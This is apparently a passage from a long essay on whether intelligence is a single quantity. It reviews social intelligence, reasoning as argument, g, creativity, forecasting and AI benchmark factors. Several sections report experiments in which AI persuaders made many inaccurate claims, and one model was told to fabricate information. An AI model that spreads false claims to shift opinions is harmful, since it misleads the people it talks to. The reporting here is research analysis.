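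A person can be better at understanding people than at managing them, or the reverse. A shy novelist, for example, may understand people very well and persuade nobody. Among later definitions, Moss and Hunt's (1927) emphasised the ability to get along with others, while Wedeck's (1947) emphasised judging people's feelings, moods and motivation correctly. A campaigner who wins a bitter referendum might do badly by Moss and Hunt's definition and well by Wedeck's.

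Early tests of social intelligence mostly measured understanding. According to *Intelligence, Social*, the George Washington Social Intelligence Test asked people to judge social situations, remember names and faces, and observe human behaviour. A good memory and careful reading help with these tasks, and also with ordinary intelligence tests. Psychologists therefore had trouble showing that social intelligence was a separate ability rather than general ability applied to social situations. The evidence for a separate ability would be better if, among people with equal IQs, those with higher social scores were more successful with other people.

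In 1987 Cantor and Kihlstrom redefined social intelligence as a person's fund of knowledge about the social world. This definition makes it harder to rank people by social intelligence, because someone who knows how to handle her own village council may not know how to handle a foreign parliament.

A persuasion trial avoids part of the problem by measuring the effect on the audience instead of what the persuader knows, but it can't show which ability produced that effect. A campaigner may have gained her 8 points by reading people well, by knowing a lot about trams, or by typing fast.

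### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue in *Why do humans reason?* that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others with arguments and judge the arguments others give them. Humans depend heavily on what others tell them, which leaves them open to deception. Listeners protect themselves by considering how competent and well-meaning a speaker is, and whether a claim fits what they already believe. A speaker they don't fully trust can still convince them by showing that rejecting the conclusion would be inconsistent with things they already accept.

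Mercier and Sperber argue that reasoning is adapted mainly for arguing with others, though it has other uses, just as the human foot can run but is better adapted for walking. Their evidence is that people often fail standard logic problems but argue skilfully when the same problems come up in an argument. People also look for support for their own side more than for the truth, which is useful to an advocate but would be a serious fault if the purpose of reasoning were to find the truth.

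*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) describes how the theory later changed. Mercier and Sperber had presented it as a version of the common view that intuition and reasoning are two kinds of thinking. By 2017 they had rejected the idea that intuition and reasoning come from different kinds of mechanism, but they still held that reasoning serves to justify oneself, convince others and evaluate what they say.

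If the theory is right, winning an argument tests reasoning on the task it evolved for. The most persuasive people would not necessarily have the most accurate beliefs, because under the theory speakers tend to be one-sided and it is up to listeners to reject bad arguments. Critics have replied that reasoning may have evolved for argument and later come to support reflection and important decisions. In that case, someone could reason very well and still be a poor persuader.

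### What made language models more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

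Because the researchers varied the models and their instructions at random, they could estimate how much many of the changes added:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power used to train the model | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of about the same size | 3.50 |
| Extra training aimed at persuasion, for openly available models | 2.32 |
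| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

Using personal information to tailor arguments to each listener made little difference in this study, though many people worry that AI will persuade this way. The number of factual claims mattered much more. It explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the versions tested.

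When models made more claims, a larger share of them was usually false. The researchers had an AI system check 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings were close to those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims more accurate than not. For claims made by the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was told to rely on facts and evidence and 78% under other instructions.

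In the most persuasive conditions, the effect was 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. The models made 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate instead of 16.0%. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person, which the 2025 experiments hadn't shown. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, they randomly assigned people to a typed conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, for the control group, an AI that discussed something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human.

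The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the ten policy positions for the study and had about eight paid hours to research them. Prizes of up to £1,000 gave them a reason to try hard. Across the first three experiments, the AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points more than the control conversation did.

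| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, the best human result. The improvement could have been due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

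The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held its speed and message length to roughly the debaters' level, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

A charity choosing between AI and canvassers for its text chats should count the AI's speed, because its donors will chat with the AI at full speed. The tie is more informative for someone who wants to know who argues better sentence by sentence. The gap may also be exaggerated, because the chat software didn't let people paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply.

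The AI also benefited from what researchers had learned from tens of thousands of earlier conversations, because its instructions for changing opinions followed the approach that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. The debaters had about five practice conversations each before the first experiment and didn't find out how persuasive they had been. If success should be discounted for experience, the AI should get less credit for its lead, though nobody knows how much less.

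The results are much less precise for individual persuaders than for groups. Each debater had about 18 conversations in the first experiment. If listeners' responses vary by about 20 points for reasons unrelated to the debater, a debater's average will typically be off by nearly 5 points. The researchers estimated that persuaders in the same group typically differed by only about 0.7 points. Reducing the error to 0.7 points would take about 800 conversations per person.

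The tournament is some evidence that people differ in persuasive skill. About 1,150 members of the public competed, and the top tenth later had a larger effect than random members of the public. But the top tenth had more practice, higher pay and the chance of large prizes, so skill may explain only part of the difference.

### Whether the effect lasts

Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up the 2026 experiments on opinions in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

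At the follow-up months later, the AI was still ahead, but its lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. A tester who measured only at the end of the conversation would have greatly overstated the practical difference between the persuaders. The follow-up also makes it less likely that participants had just been telling researchers what they wanted to hear, because they would have had little reason to keep that up for months.

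How long to wait before measuring the effect depends on the persuader's goal. A campaigner working the day before an election needs the effect to last one day, while someone trying to convert people to a new religion needs it to last for years.

### Whether opinions predict actions

A person who rates a charity more highly may still give it nothing. In the last of the 2026 experiments, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. People who talked to the AI gave about 21p more than the control group, and people who talked to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave about 7p more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither group's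 donations differed detectably from the control group's.

That experiment suggests that AI can change both opinions and actions, but not that whatever changes opinions most also changes actions most. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with real petitions on topics such as nuclear weapons and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address on a separate website and submitted the form. In two experiments with 14,779 people in total, conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

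The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, these figures are very imprecise, and the first is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The second is also limited because the versions differed little in their effect on signing, which they all raised by between 16.2 and 23.7 points.

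The instruction to provide facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions in the second experiment but produced the fewest signatures, which is better evidence that the two effects differ. Opinions also changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, whereas signing increased mostly among people who already did.

A campaigner could get people to sign a petition without changing anyone's mind, and a study that measured only opinions would score her at zero. Opinions and actions need separate scores, and which one matters depends on the goal.

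### How much depends on the audience

In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the position. This 5.8-point difference is larger than the 3.6-point difference between elite debaters and random members of the public in 2026. A mediocre persuader whose audience mostly disagrees at first could therefore score higher than an elite debater whose audience mostly agrees already.

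The gap between persuaders also depends on the audience. In 2026 the AI's lead over people was 8.7 points among listeners who were fairly opposed at the start and 3.7 among those who were fairly supportive. It was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. The lead also varied by issue, from 3.0 to 9.6 points, but the AI was ahead on all ten.

All of these listeners were paid online volunteers. The opinion conversations in 2026 typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would discuss policy with a stranger for that long without being paid. People who would never sign up for such a study may also respond differently. A trial measures how well someone persuades people who are already listening, but outside a trial, getting people to listen may be harder than persuading them.

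### Influence won by false claims

If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, someone who lies successfully has shown some intelligence. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, uses "intelligence" to mean capabilities, whatever process produces them, and mentions social manipulation alongside scientific discovery and strategic planning. One can condemn manipulation and still accept that it may take ability.

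Someone who is willing to say anything has more options than someone who sticks to the truth. If both gain 10 points, the honest persuader has arguably done something harder. Testers could apply the same rule to everyone, for example by disqualifying any conversation that contains a serious falsehood. They would then have to check every claim, and the rule would penalise honest mistakes as heavily as lies.

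The experiments suggest that false claims mostly accompany persuasion rather than cause it. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up in the 2025 study, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it wasn't more persuasive. Inaccuracy doesn't always accompany persuasion either. In the 2026 experiments, some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

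In 2026, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of claims that were false.

This weakens the case that listeners' judgement makes influence a test of good reasoning. Mercier and Sperber could reply that one of the main defences they describe is adjusting trust in a speaker over time, which people can't do in a single chat with a stranger. A canvasser who lies to her neighbours may persuade them this week and find that nobody believes her next year. A trial that ends after one conversation doesn't measure that loss of trust, so it overstates how effective lying is.

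It is better to report accuracy alongside the effect than to combine the two. Suppose two persuaders each gain 10 points, one with 95% of her claims accurate and the other with 70%. They are equally influential, but the first has given much better evidence that she understands the subject. To combine influence and accuracy into a single score, we would have to decide how many points of influence to deduct for a false claim, and we can't determine that from the trial.

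### Status and authority

Random assignment removes one advantage of status, the friendly audiences that well-known people attract. A popular politician's rally is full of people who already agree with him. If listeners are assigned to him at random, they will on average hold the same views as the control group before he speaks.

Random assignment doesn't remove the effect of a persuader's authority. Suppose a doctor raises people's willingness to have a flu jab by 14 points, while a salesman raises it by 5. The doctor caused a bigger change, but her arguments may have been better or people may simply have trusted her title. Testers can find out which by also choosing at random which listeners learn that she is a doctor. If she raises willingness by 14 points when they know and 6 when they don't, her title accounts for about 8 points, and without it she leads the salesman by only 1 point.

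The debaters and canvassers in the 2026 experiments had typed conversations with strangers, so they had no existing relationship to rely on. This makes the comparison with AI a fairer test of argument, but less informative about everyday persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust, and that experienced politicians or negotiators might do better than the people tested.

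Removing status from a test can also remove the results of skill. A nurse who has spent ten years building trust in a neighbourhood may persuade more people there to get vaccinated than any stranger could. That trust would not count in an anonymous chat, although building it may have taken more understanding of people than anything she could type in 14 minutes. Bingley and colleagues want tests to include what other people contribute to someone's success, so they would count that trust. A health service choosing whom to send to the neighbourhood should count it too.

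## Whether success at one goal goes with success at the others

Most evidence on whether people who succeed at one goal tend to succeed at others comes from mental tests. Psychologists have compared these tests with each other for over a century and, less often, with forecasting, creativity or leadership.

### What *g* shows and what it leaves open

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews what psychologists have learned about *g* since Spearman's work in 1904. They have found positive correlations between test scores in many sets of tests and many populations, and *g* hardly depends on which tests they choose. When researchers derived *g* separately from different sets of tests, the resulting measures of *g* correlated above 0.95. *g* also helps predict job performance, education and health.

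Psychologists usually derive *g* by *factor analysis*, which looks for a few underlying scores that would account for the correlations among many tests. A simpler relative, *principal component analysis*, finds the weighted total of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. In humans, this total (the *first component*) typically captures 40% to 60%. If there are k tests and every pair has the same correlation r, its share is:

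(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With seven tests and correlations of 0.5, the share is 4/7, or 57%.

The calculation uses only the correlations, so it can't show what caused them. In the earlier example, each test draws equally on four unrelated abilities. With seven abilities and seven tests, a tester can choose the abilities so that any two tests share exactly two. (If we number the abilities 1 to 7, the sets 1236, 1257, 1345, 1467, 2347, 2456 and 3567 work.) Every correlation is then 0.5 and the first component captures 57% of the variation, as much as in real people. But each ability contributes to only four of the seven tests, and the "general factor" is just each person's average across the seven abilities.

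Krakauer therefore separates psychometric *g*, the statistical pattern, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that makes people do well on all the tests. Spearman thought this capacity was a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists suggested processing speed or a particular brain network. Other theorists accept the pattern but deny that such a capacity exists.

If one quantity lies behind success at every goal, something like psychological *g* must exist. Psychometric *g* is compatible with there being several abilities, especially as John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor analyses found broad abilities, such as reasoning and acquired knowledge, at the level below it. Most mental tests consist of short questions with correct answers, so even a real psychological *g* might matter little for writing songs or persuading people.

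### Test scores and forecasting accuracy

Mellers and colleagues gave their volunteers several mental tests before the forecasting tournament. One was a short version of Raven's matrices, in which people work out which piece completes an abstract pattern. The patterns are new to most people, so the test is a reasonable measure of problem solving, and its correlation with accuracy connects two of the four goals. The correlation was 0.23. (The published figure is negative because lower Brier scores are better.)

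Scores on two tests of whether people resist tempting wrong answers correlated with accuracy at 0.15 and 0.14. In one question, people read that all flowers have petals and that roses have petals, then decide whether it follows that roses are flowers. It doesn't, but many people say it does because they know that roses are flowers.

A correlation of 0.23 is small. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick two volunteers at random, the one who did better on the matrices will also be the better forecaster about 57% of the time.

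Political knowledge predicted accuracy about as well as the mental tests did. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.30 with working in a team, 0.30 with time spent deliberating, and 0.49 with updating forecasts often. Updating helps partly because questions get easier as the deadline approaches. When Mellers and colleagues counted only first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, but the other relationships remained strong. Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock's claim that commitment to updating and self-improvement predicts who becomes a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does, but could not find how Tetlock had measured it.

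The correlation between matrix scores and accuracy was also lower late in the tournament, at 0.10 for the last 50 questions compared with 0.22 for the first 50. Practice may have let people with lower matrix scores catch up. This would fit Chollet's view, since quick learners should have their biggest advantage before everyone has practised, and a record built up over two years would be a weaker measure of how fast someone learns. But the later questions may also have rewarded different skills.

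### How noise and selection lower a correlation

Luck affects both test scores and forecasting records, and it makes the correlation between them smaller than the correlation between the underlying abilities. The *reliability* of a score is the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between people instead of chance. If we know both reliabilities, we can estimate the correlation that perfectly reliable scores would have:

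Corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

Suppose scores on a puzzle test have a correlation of 0.25 with a panel's ratings of people's songs. The test has a reliability of 0.8 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.5. The square root of 0.8 × 0.5 is about 0.63, so the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.25 / 0.63, or about 0.40.

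The correction matters less for forecasting because the scores were fairly reliable. Reliability was 0.71 for the matrices and 0.88 for forecasting accuracy, so the correction raises the correlation from 0.23 to about 0.29. Unreliable scores therefore can't explain most of the gap between this result and a perfect correlation.

The corrected figure is the right one for judging whether two abilities are related, but an employer who uses the puzzle test to choose songwriters has to work with the uncorrected 0.25. The correction also magnifies uncertainty. If the observed correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35, the corrected one could range from 0.24 to 0.55, even if we know the reliabilities exactly. The correction also assumes that luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the other. If people took both tests on the same day and some of them had slept badly, part of the observed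 correlation would already be due to bad sleep rather than ability.

A correlation is also lower when the people studied are similar in the trait being measured. Height helps in basketball, but it doesn't predict well which professionals score most, because nearly all of them are tall. The forecasters were a selected group too. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on the matrices, compared with 7.07 for a sample of first-year students at the University of Toronto, and on one of the tests with tempting wrong answers they did about as well as students at MIT.

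If the general population's scores are u times as spread out as the sample's, a common estimate of the correlation in the population is:

u × r / √(1 + r² × (u² − 1))

With u = 1.5, the forecasters' correlation of 0.23 would become about 0.33. But 1.5 is only an example, and the formula assumes that an extra point on the matrices goes with the same average improvement in forecasting at every level of ability.

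Other kinds of selection can make two unrelated abilities look opposed. Suppose forecasting and persuading are unrelated, and a firm hires everyone who is good at one or both, and no one else. All of its bad forecasters are then good persuaders, but only some of its good forecasters are. Someone who knew only the firm's staff might conclude that being good at one makes people bad at the other.

### Intelligence and creativity

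*The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies of 34,610 people and found an overall correlation of 0.25 between intelligence and divergent thinking. An earlier analysis by Kim (2005) had found 0.17. Gerwig and colleagues attribute the increase to correcting for unreliable scores, a correction the 0.25 already includes.

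Measurement error can make a correlation look weaker than it is. An older study of 151 children originally reported a correlation of only 0.09, but a later analysis that separated measurement error from ability found 0.22.

The correlation with intelligence also depends on how researchers measure divergent thinking. It rose to between 0.31 and 0.37 when people took the tasks under test conditions, were told to be creative, and were scored for originality. That might mean that originality needs more intelligence than listing ideas does, or that a formal test of creativity is more like an intelligence test. *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving* notes that creativity tests that require people to converge on an answer correlate more strongly with intelligence than tests that only require many different ideas. We would expect this, because a creativity test with correct answers is partly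 a problem-solving test.

Actual creative work is less closely related to test scores. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found a correlation of 0.16 across 30 studies, with a stronger link for achievement in science than in the arts. Mental tests may therefore predict who will design a good experiment better than who will write a good song, though part of the difference may arise because scientists need academic qualifications, which select for test-taking ability.

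These correlations don't establish how the two abilities are related. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* recounts that Sternberg and O'Hara considered five possibilities: creativity is part of intelligence, intelligence is part of creativity, the two overlap, they are the same thing, or they are separate and correlate only by accident. Sternberg and O'Hara found some evidence for all five.

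### The claim of a threshold

According to the *threshold hypothesis*, intelligence helps creativity only up to an IQ of about 120. Researchers often attribute this idea to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, but Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* that he thought a high IQ was almost necessary for high creativity but did not guarantee it. On a graph of creativity against IQ, the points would roughly fill a triangle, with few creative people at low IQs and a wide range of creativity at high ones. Average creativity could then keep rising with IQ, even above 120.

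Many studies tested for a threshold by calculating the correlation between IQ and creativity separately for people with IQs above and below 120. This method can show a threshold where none exists, because IQ varies less among people above 120. Suppose the correlation is 0.25 in the whole population and each extra IQ point brings the same average gain in creativity at every level. If both scores follow a bell curve, the correlation will be about 0.21 among people below 120 and only 0.10 among people above it.

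Weiss and colleagues looked for a threshold using three methods that treat IQ as a continuous scale instead of splitting people into two groups. They found none with any method in either of two samples of about 450 people each, and they recommend abandoning the threshold hypothesis.

Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, found an overall correlation of 0.12 among 9,358 students in a Hong Kong enrichment programme, with no break at an IQ of 120. The best-fitting line bent at an IQ of about 102. Below that point, ten extra IQ points went with about one more idea on the alternative uses task, and above it with about 0.3 more.

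That bend is weak evidence for a lower threshold. The students' average IQ was about 120, so if scores followed a bell curve, only about a tenth of the students scored below 102. The model with a bend was only slightly better than a straight line by the researchers' own criterion. Chiang and colleagues also counted ideas without rating their originality.

### Leadership and persuasion

The largest body of evidence on influence is about leaders. Judge, Colbert and Ilies combined 151 samples in *Intelligence and leadership* (2004) and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership, or 0.27 after correcting for selected samples. They concluded that the relationship was considerably weaker than researchers had thought. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* reports correlations of around 0.20 from several such analyses. It also describes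 a later study in which children with higher cognitive ability were more likely to hold leadership roles as adults. Because the researchers measured ability first, leadership can't have caused the higher scores, though family background might have contributed to both.

Leadership is only a rough measure of influence. Someone may become a leader through seniority or contacts, and a good leader may succeed mainly by planning well. Leadership also correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed to others than with their scores on written tests, possibly because people assume that leaders are clever.

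Persuasion may depend on qualities that mental tests mostly miss. The Association for Psychological Science's *Quick Thinkers Are Charismatic* describes research in which people who were faster at answering general knowledge questions and doing visual tasks seemed more charismatic to their friends, regardless of IQ. Dolan's (2023) *Women, liberals, and the intellectually humble tend to write more persuasive political arguments* reports that readers found arguments more persuasive when the writers were more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Mellers and colleagues found that open-minded thinkers were slightly better forecasters (a correlation of 0.10), so forecasting and persuasion might have something in common besides intelligence. This is speculative, because the last two studies tested different people with different questionnaires.

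Giving mental tests to the persuaders in a randomised trial would be more direct, but individual scores from such trials are very unreliable. The elite debaters in the 2026 experiment had true differences of about 0.7 points and chance errors of nearly 5 points, which imply a reliability of about 0.02. Even if debating skill depended on intelligence alone and the researchers measured intelligence perfectly, the observed correlation between intelligence and the debaters' scores would be only about 0.15. A trial of this size could easily miss a very strong relationship.

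### Pairs of goals

There are six possible pairs among the four goals. The studies of individuals compare mental tests, which mostly measure problem solving, with each of the other three:

| Pair | What researchers compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Problem solving and forecasting | Raven's matrices and accuracy | 0.23, or about 0.29 corrected for unreliability |
| Problem solving and artefacts | Intelligence tests and divergent thinking | 0.25, already corrected for unreliability |
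| Problem solving and artefacts | Intelligence tests and creative achievement | 0.16 |
| Problem solving and influence | Intelligence and leadership | 0.21, or 0.27 corrected for selected samples |

None of these studies correlated forecasting with creativity, forecasting with influence, or creativity with influence. The correlations in the table put only very loose limits on those three. If problem solving correlates 0.23 with forecasting and 0.25 with creativity, the correlation between forecasting and creativity could mathematically be anything from −0.88 to 1.

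If the ability that the mental tests measure were the only thing forecasting and creativity had in common, the correlation between them would be the product of their correlations with the tests, 0.23 × 0.25, or about 0.06. A much higher correlation, such as 0.3, would mean that they share something else. It could be another ability, a general ability that mental tests measure badly, or an advantage such as education or free time.

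The correlations in the table are all positive, which is evidence against the abilities being completely independent, but their small size is stronger evidence against using one number for all four goals. Even a correlation of 0.29 leaves more than 90% of the variation in one score unexplained by the other. Defenders of a single quantity can reply that knowledge, effort and opportunity hide it, but that reply is fair only if the correlations rise once researchers take these into account. On Chollet's view, researchers should have made that comparison from the start.

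### Collective intelligence in groups

Woolley and colleagues reported in 2010 that a single factor, which they called *collective intelligence*, accounted for over 40% of the variation in how well groups did on a range of tasks. The tasks included generating ideas, making judgements and negotiating, so they touched on making artefacts, problem solving and, to a small extent, influencing people. Later studies found that the factor helped to predict how groups performed in other settings.

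Groups whose members were better at working out what other people think and feel had higher collective intelligence. Groups with more women also scored higher, which Woolley attributes to women being better at this on average. Most personality traits correlated only weakly with collective intelligence.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the evidence in 2017 and judged the support for a general factor in group performance weak. One of their objections was that groups that make little effort do badly on every task, which can create positive correlations between otherwise unrelated tasks.

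A few groups that don't try can make scores on otherwise unrelated tasks correlate. Suppose a tenth of the groups don't try and score, on average, two standard deviations below the rest on each of five such tasks. The correlation between any two tasks will be about 0.26, and the first component will capture 41% of the variation. That is about the size of the factor Woolley and colleagues found, though the example doesn't show that lack of effort produced their result.

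Christoph Riedl, Woolley, Malone and others responded in 2021 with data from 22 studies and more than 1,300 groups. They again found a general factor, which makes it less likely that the original result was an accident of a few small samples. How well members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skills did. But Woolley counts effort among the group processes that contribute to collective intelligence, so part of the disagreement is about whether a group's willingness to try should count as intelligence.

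The factor found in groups is at best modest evidence that a single quantity underlies success at every goal. It does show that a factor need not correspond to one capacity inside one brain, because a group's score depends on how its members share information and divide the work.

### Common factors in AI benchmark scores

AI models' scores on different benchmarks correlate even more strongly than people's scores on mental tests. Each of these analyses found one factor that accounted for most of the variation between models:

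| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The first row comes from *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) and the second from *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). The analyses used different statistical methods, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. Krakauer's five benchmarks test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. He warns that his conclusions are provisional because his samples are small.

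*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, rather than the single factor found in some other analyses.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index assumes a single dimension of capability. It fits one capability number for each model, and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark, to reproduce the known scores as closely as possible. If the fit were perfect, a model that was ahead on one benchmark would be ahead on all of them. A close fit means that models seldom change order by a large margin from one benchmark to another, which makes the index useful for predicting a missing score. A close fit doesn't show that a single ability causes the scores, just as *g* doesn't show this in people.

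### How shared growth creates a common factor

Among children aged 4 to 14, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Something similar can happen with AI models. Suppose that four models come out in one year and four in the next, with these scores on a coding test and a poetry test:

| Year | Coding and poetry scores of the four models |
|---|---|
| First | 35 and 35, 35 and 45, 45 and 35, 45 and 45 |
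| Second | 65 and 65, 65 and 75, 75 and 65, 75 and 75 |

Within each year, the models' coding and poetry scores are unrelated. But across all eight models the correlation is 0.90, because both scores rose between the two years.

Real models improve together for several reasons. Developers train newer models with more computing power and more data, and different companies use much of the same text from the internet. Developers also know which benchmarks matter and try to do well on them. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had higher general scores, though with diminishing returns. In the analysis of 29 models, comprehension correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

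Krakauer tested how much release dates mattered by subtracting the score that each model's date would predict. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the common factor remained. But models released in the same month can differ greatly in size. A large model may beat a small one at everything because its developer spent more on it, and subtracting the effect of the date doesn't remove that advantage.

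Such a factor could reflect a general ability that larger models have, or just the benefit of spending more on training. Ilić and Gignac ask a related question, whether the models show intelligence or only achievement. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac favour achievement, because the scores look more like acquired knowledge than an ability to handle unfamiliar problems. Chollet's view leads to the same suspicion, because if training on more text raises every score, the scores will correlate whether or not the models have become better at learning from a given amount of experience.

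### Signs of specialisation

Krakauer also sees evidence that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It accounted for only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. As Krakauer says, four models are too few to confirm the change. The newer models were also a more select group, and scores on some benchmarks were close to the maximum. Both lower correlations, just as testing only people with high IQs lowers the correlations between their test scores.

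After removing the general factor, Krakauer also found that competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming. Correlations between members of different pairs were mostly negative. He takes this as evidence of specialised abilities beneath the general factor.

The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Subtracting a roughly equally weighted average from a model's five scores means that if the model is above its average on one benchmark, it must be below it on at least one other. If the benchmarks contribute equally, the remaining correlations must average about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. How the benchmarks pair up is more informative, because the subtraction doesn't determine that. But with 19 models, a few unusual ones could strongly affect the pairs.

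### Whether AI's other abilities rise with general capability

The benchmarks in these analyses mostly test knowledge, mathematics and programming, so a common factor among them does not prove a link to forecasting, creativity or persuasion, just as *g* does not prove one in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong factor partly as a weakness of current testing, since many benchmarks may measure the same thing.

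The evidence for the other three goals is more mixed. AI forecasting has improved alongside benchmark scores, but the best systems also search for news and combine several models' forecasts, so their accuracy doesn't measure one model's capability. For creativity, GPT-4 beat the older GPT-3.5 at naming unrelated words and at writing, but smaller models generally outscored larger ones in Nakajima and colleagues' test with cue words.

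Models become more persuasive with scale, but in the 2025 experiments a newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than an older one of about the same size, and the gain was larger than would be expected from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The newer version may have been more capable in general, or its developer may have trained it in a way that happened to help with persuasion. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing many models of similar size and age on all four goals. This would also remove much of the shared improvement that inflates the correlations between goals.

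## Ways to put the four measures on one scale

A company choosing between two job candidates, or between two AI models, may want a single score that covers all four goals. Averaging the raw scores would give nonsense. Suppose someone has a Brier score of 0.15, solves 40% of a set of puzzles, gets a panel rating of 6 out of 10 for a song, and shifts an audience's opinion by 8 points. The average of 0.15, 40, 6 and 8 is about 13.5, but it falls to about 3.6 if we write 40% as 0.4. The average would also fall if the person became better at forecasting, because the Brier score is the only one of the four for which lower is better.

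We could instead put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores better, using 1 minus the Brier score for forecasting. Somebody who always says 50% would then get 0.75, and a superb forecaster might get 0.95. If panel ratings of songs run from 0.2 to 0.9, songs will affect the ranking much more than forecasts, even if we give the two equal weight. An opinion shift of 8 points out of 100 would score only 0.08, although elite debaters did about that well in the 2026 persuasion experiments.

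Anyone who combines the scores therefore needs both a common range and a reason to treat a given gain at one goal as equal to a given gain at another.

### Position among people

The most familiar method is to compare each score with other people's. Testers can express the result in *standard deviations*, a measure of how far scores typically are from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average does better than about 84% of people.

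Suppose A and B have these scores, in standard deviations from the human mean:

| | Forecasting | Problem solving | Artefacts | Influence | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.875 | 0.70 |

B leads if the four goals count equally, but A can lead if forecasting counts most and influence least. Each is better than the other at some goals, so the ranking depends on the weights. A leads when 1.5 times the weight on forecasting, plus the weight on problem solving, is more than the weight on artefacts plus twice the weight on influence.

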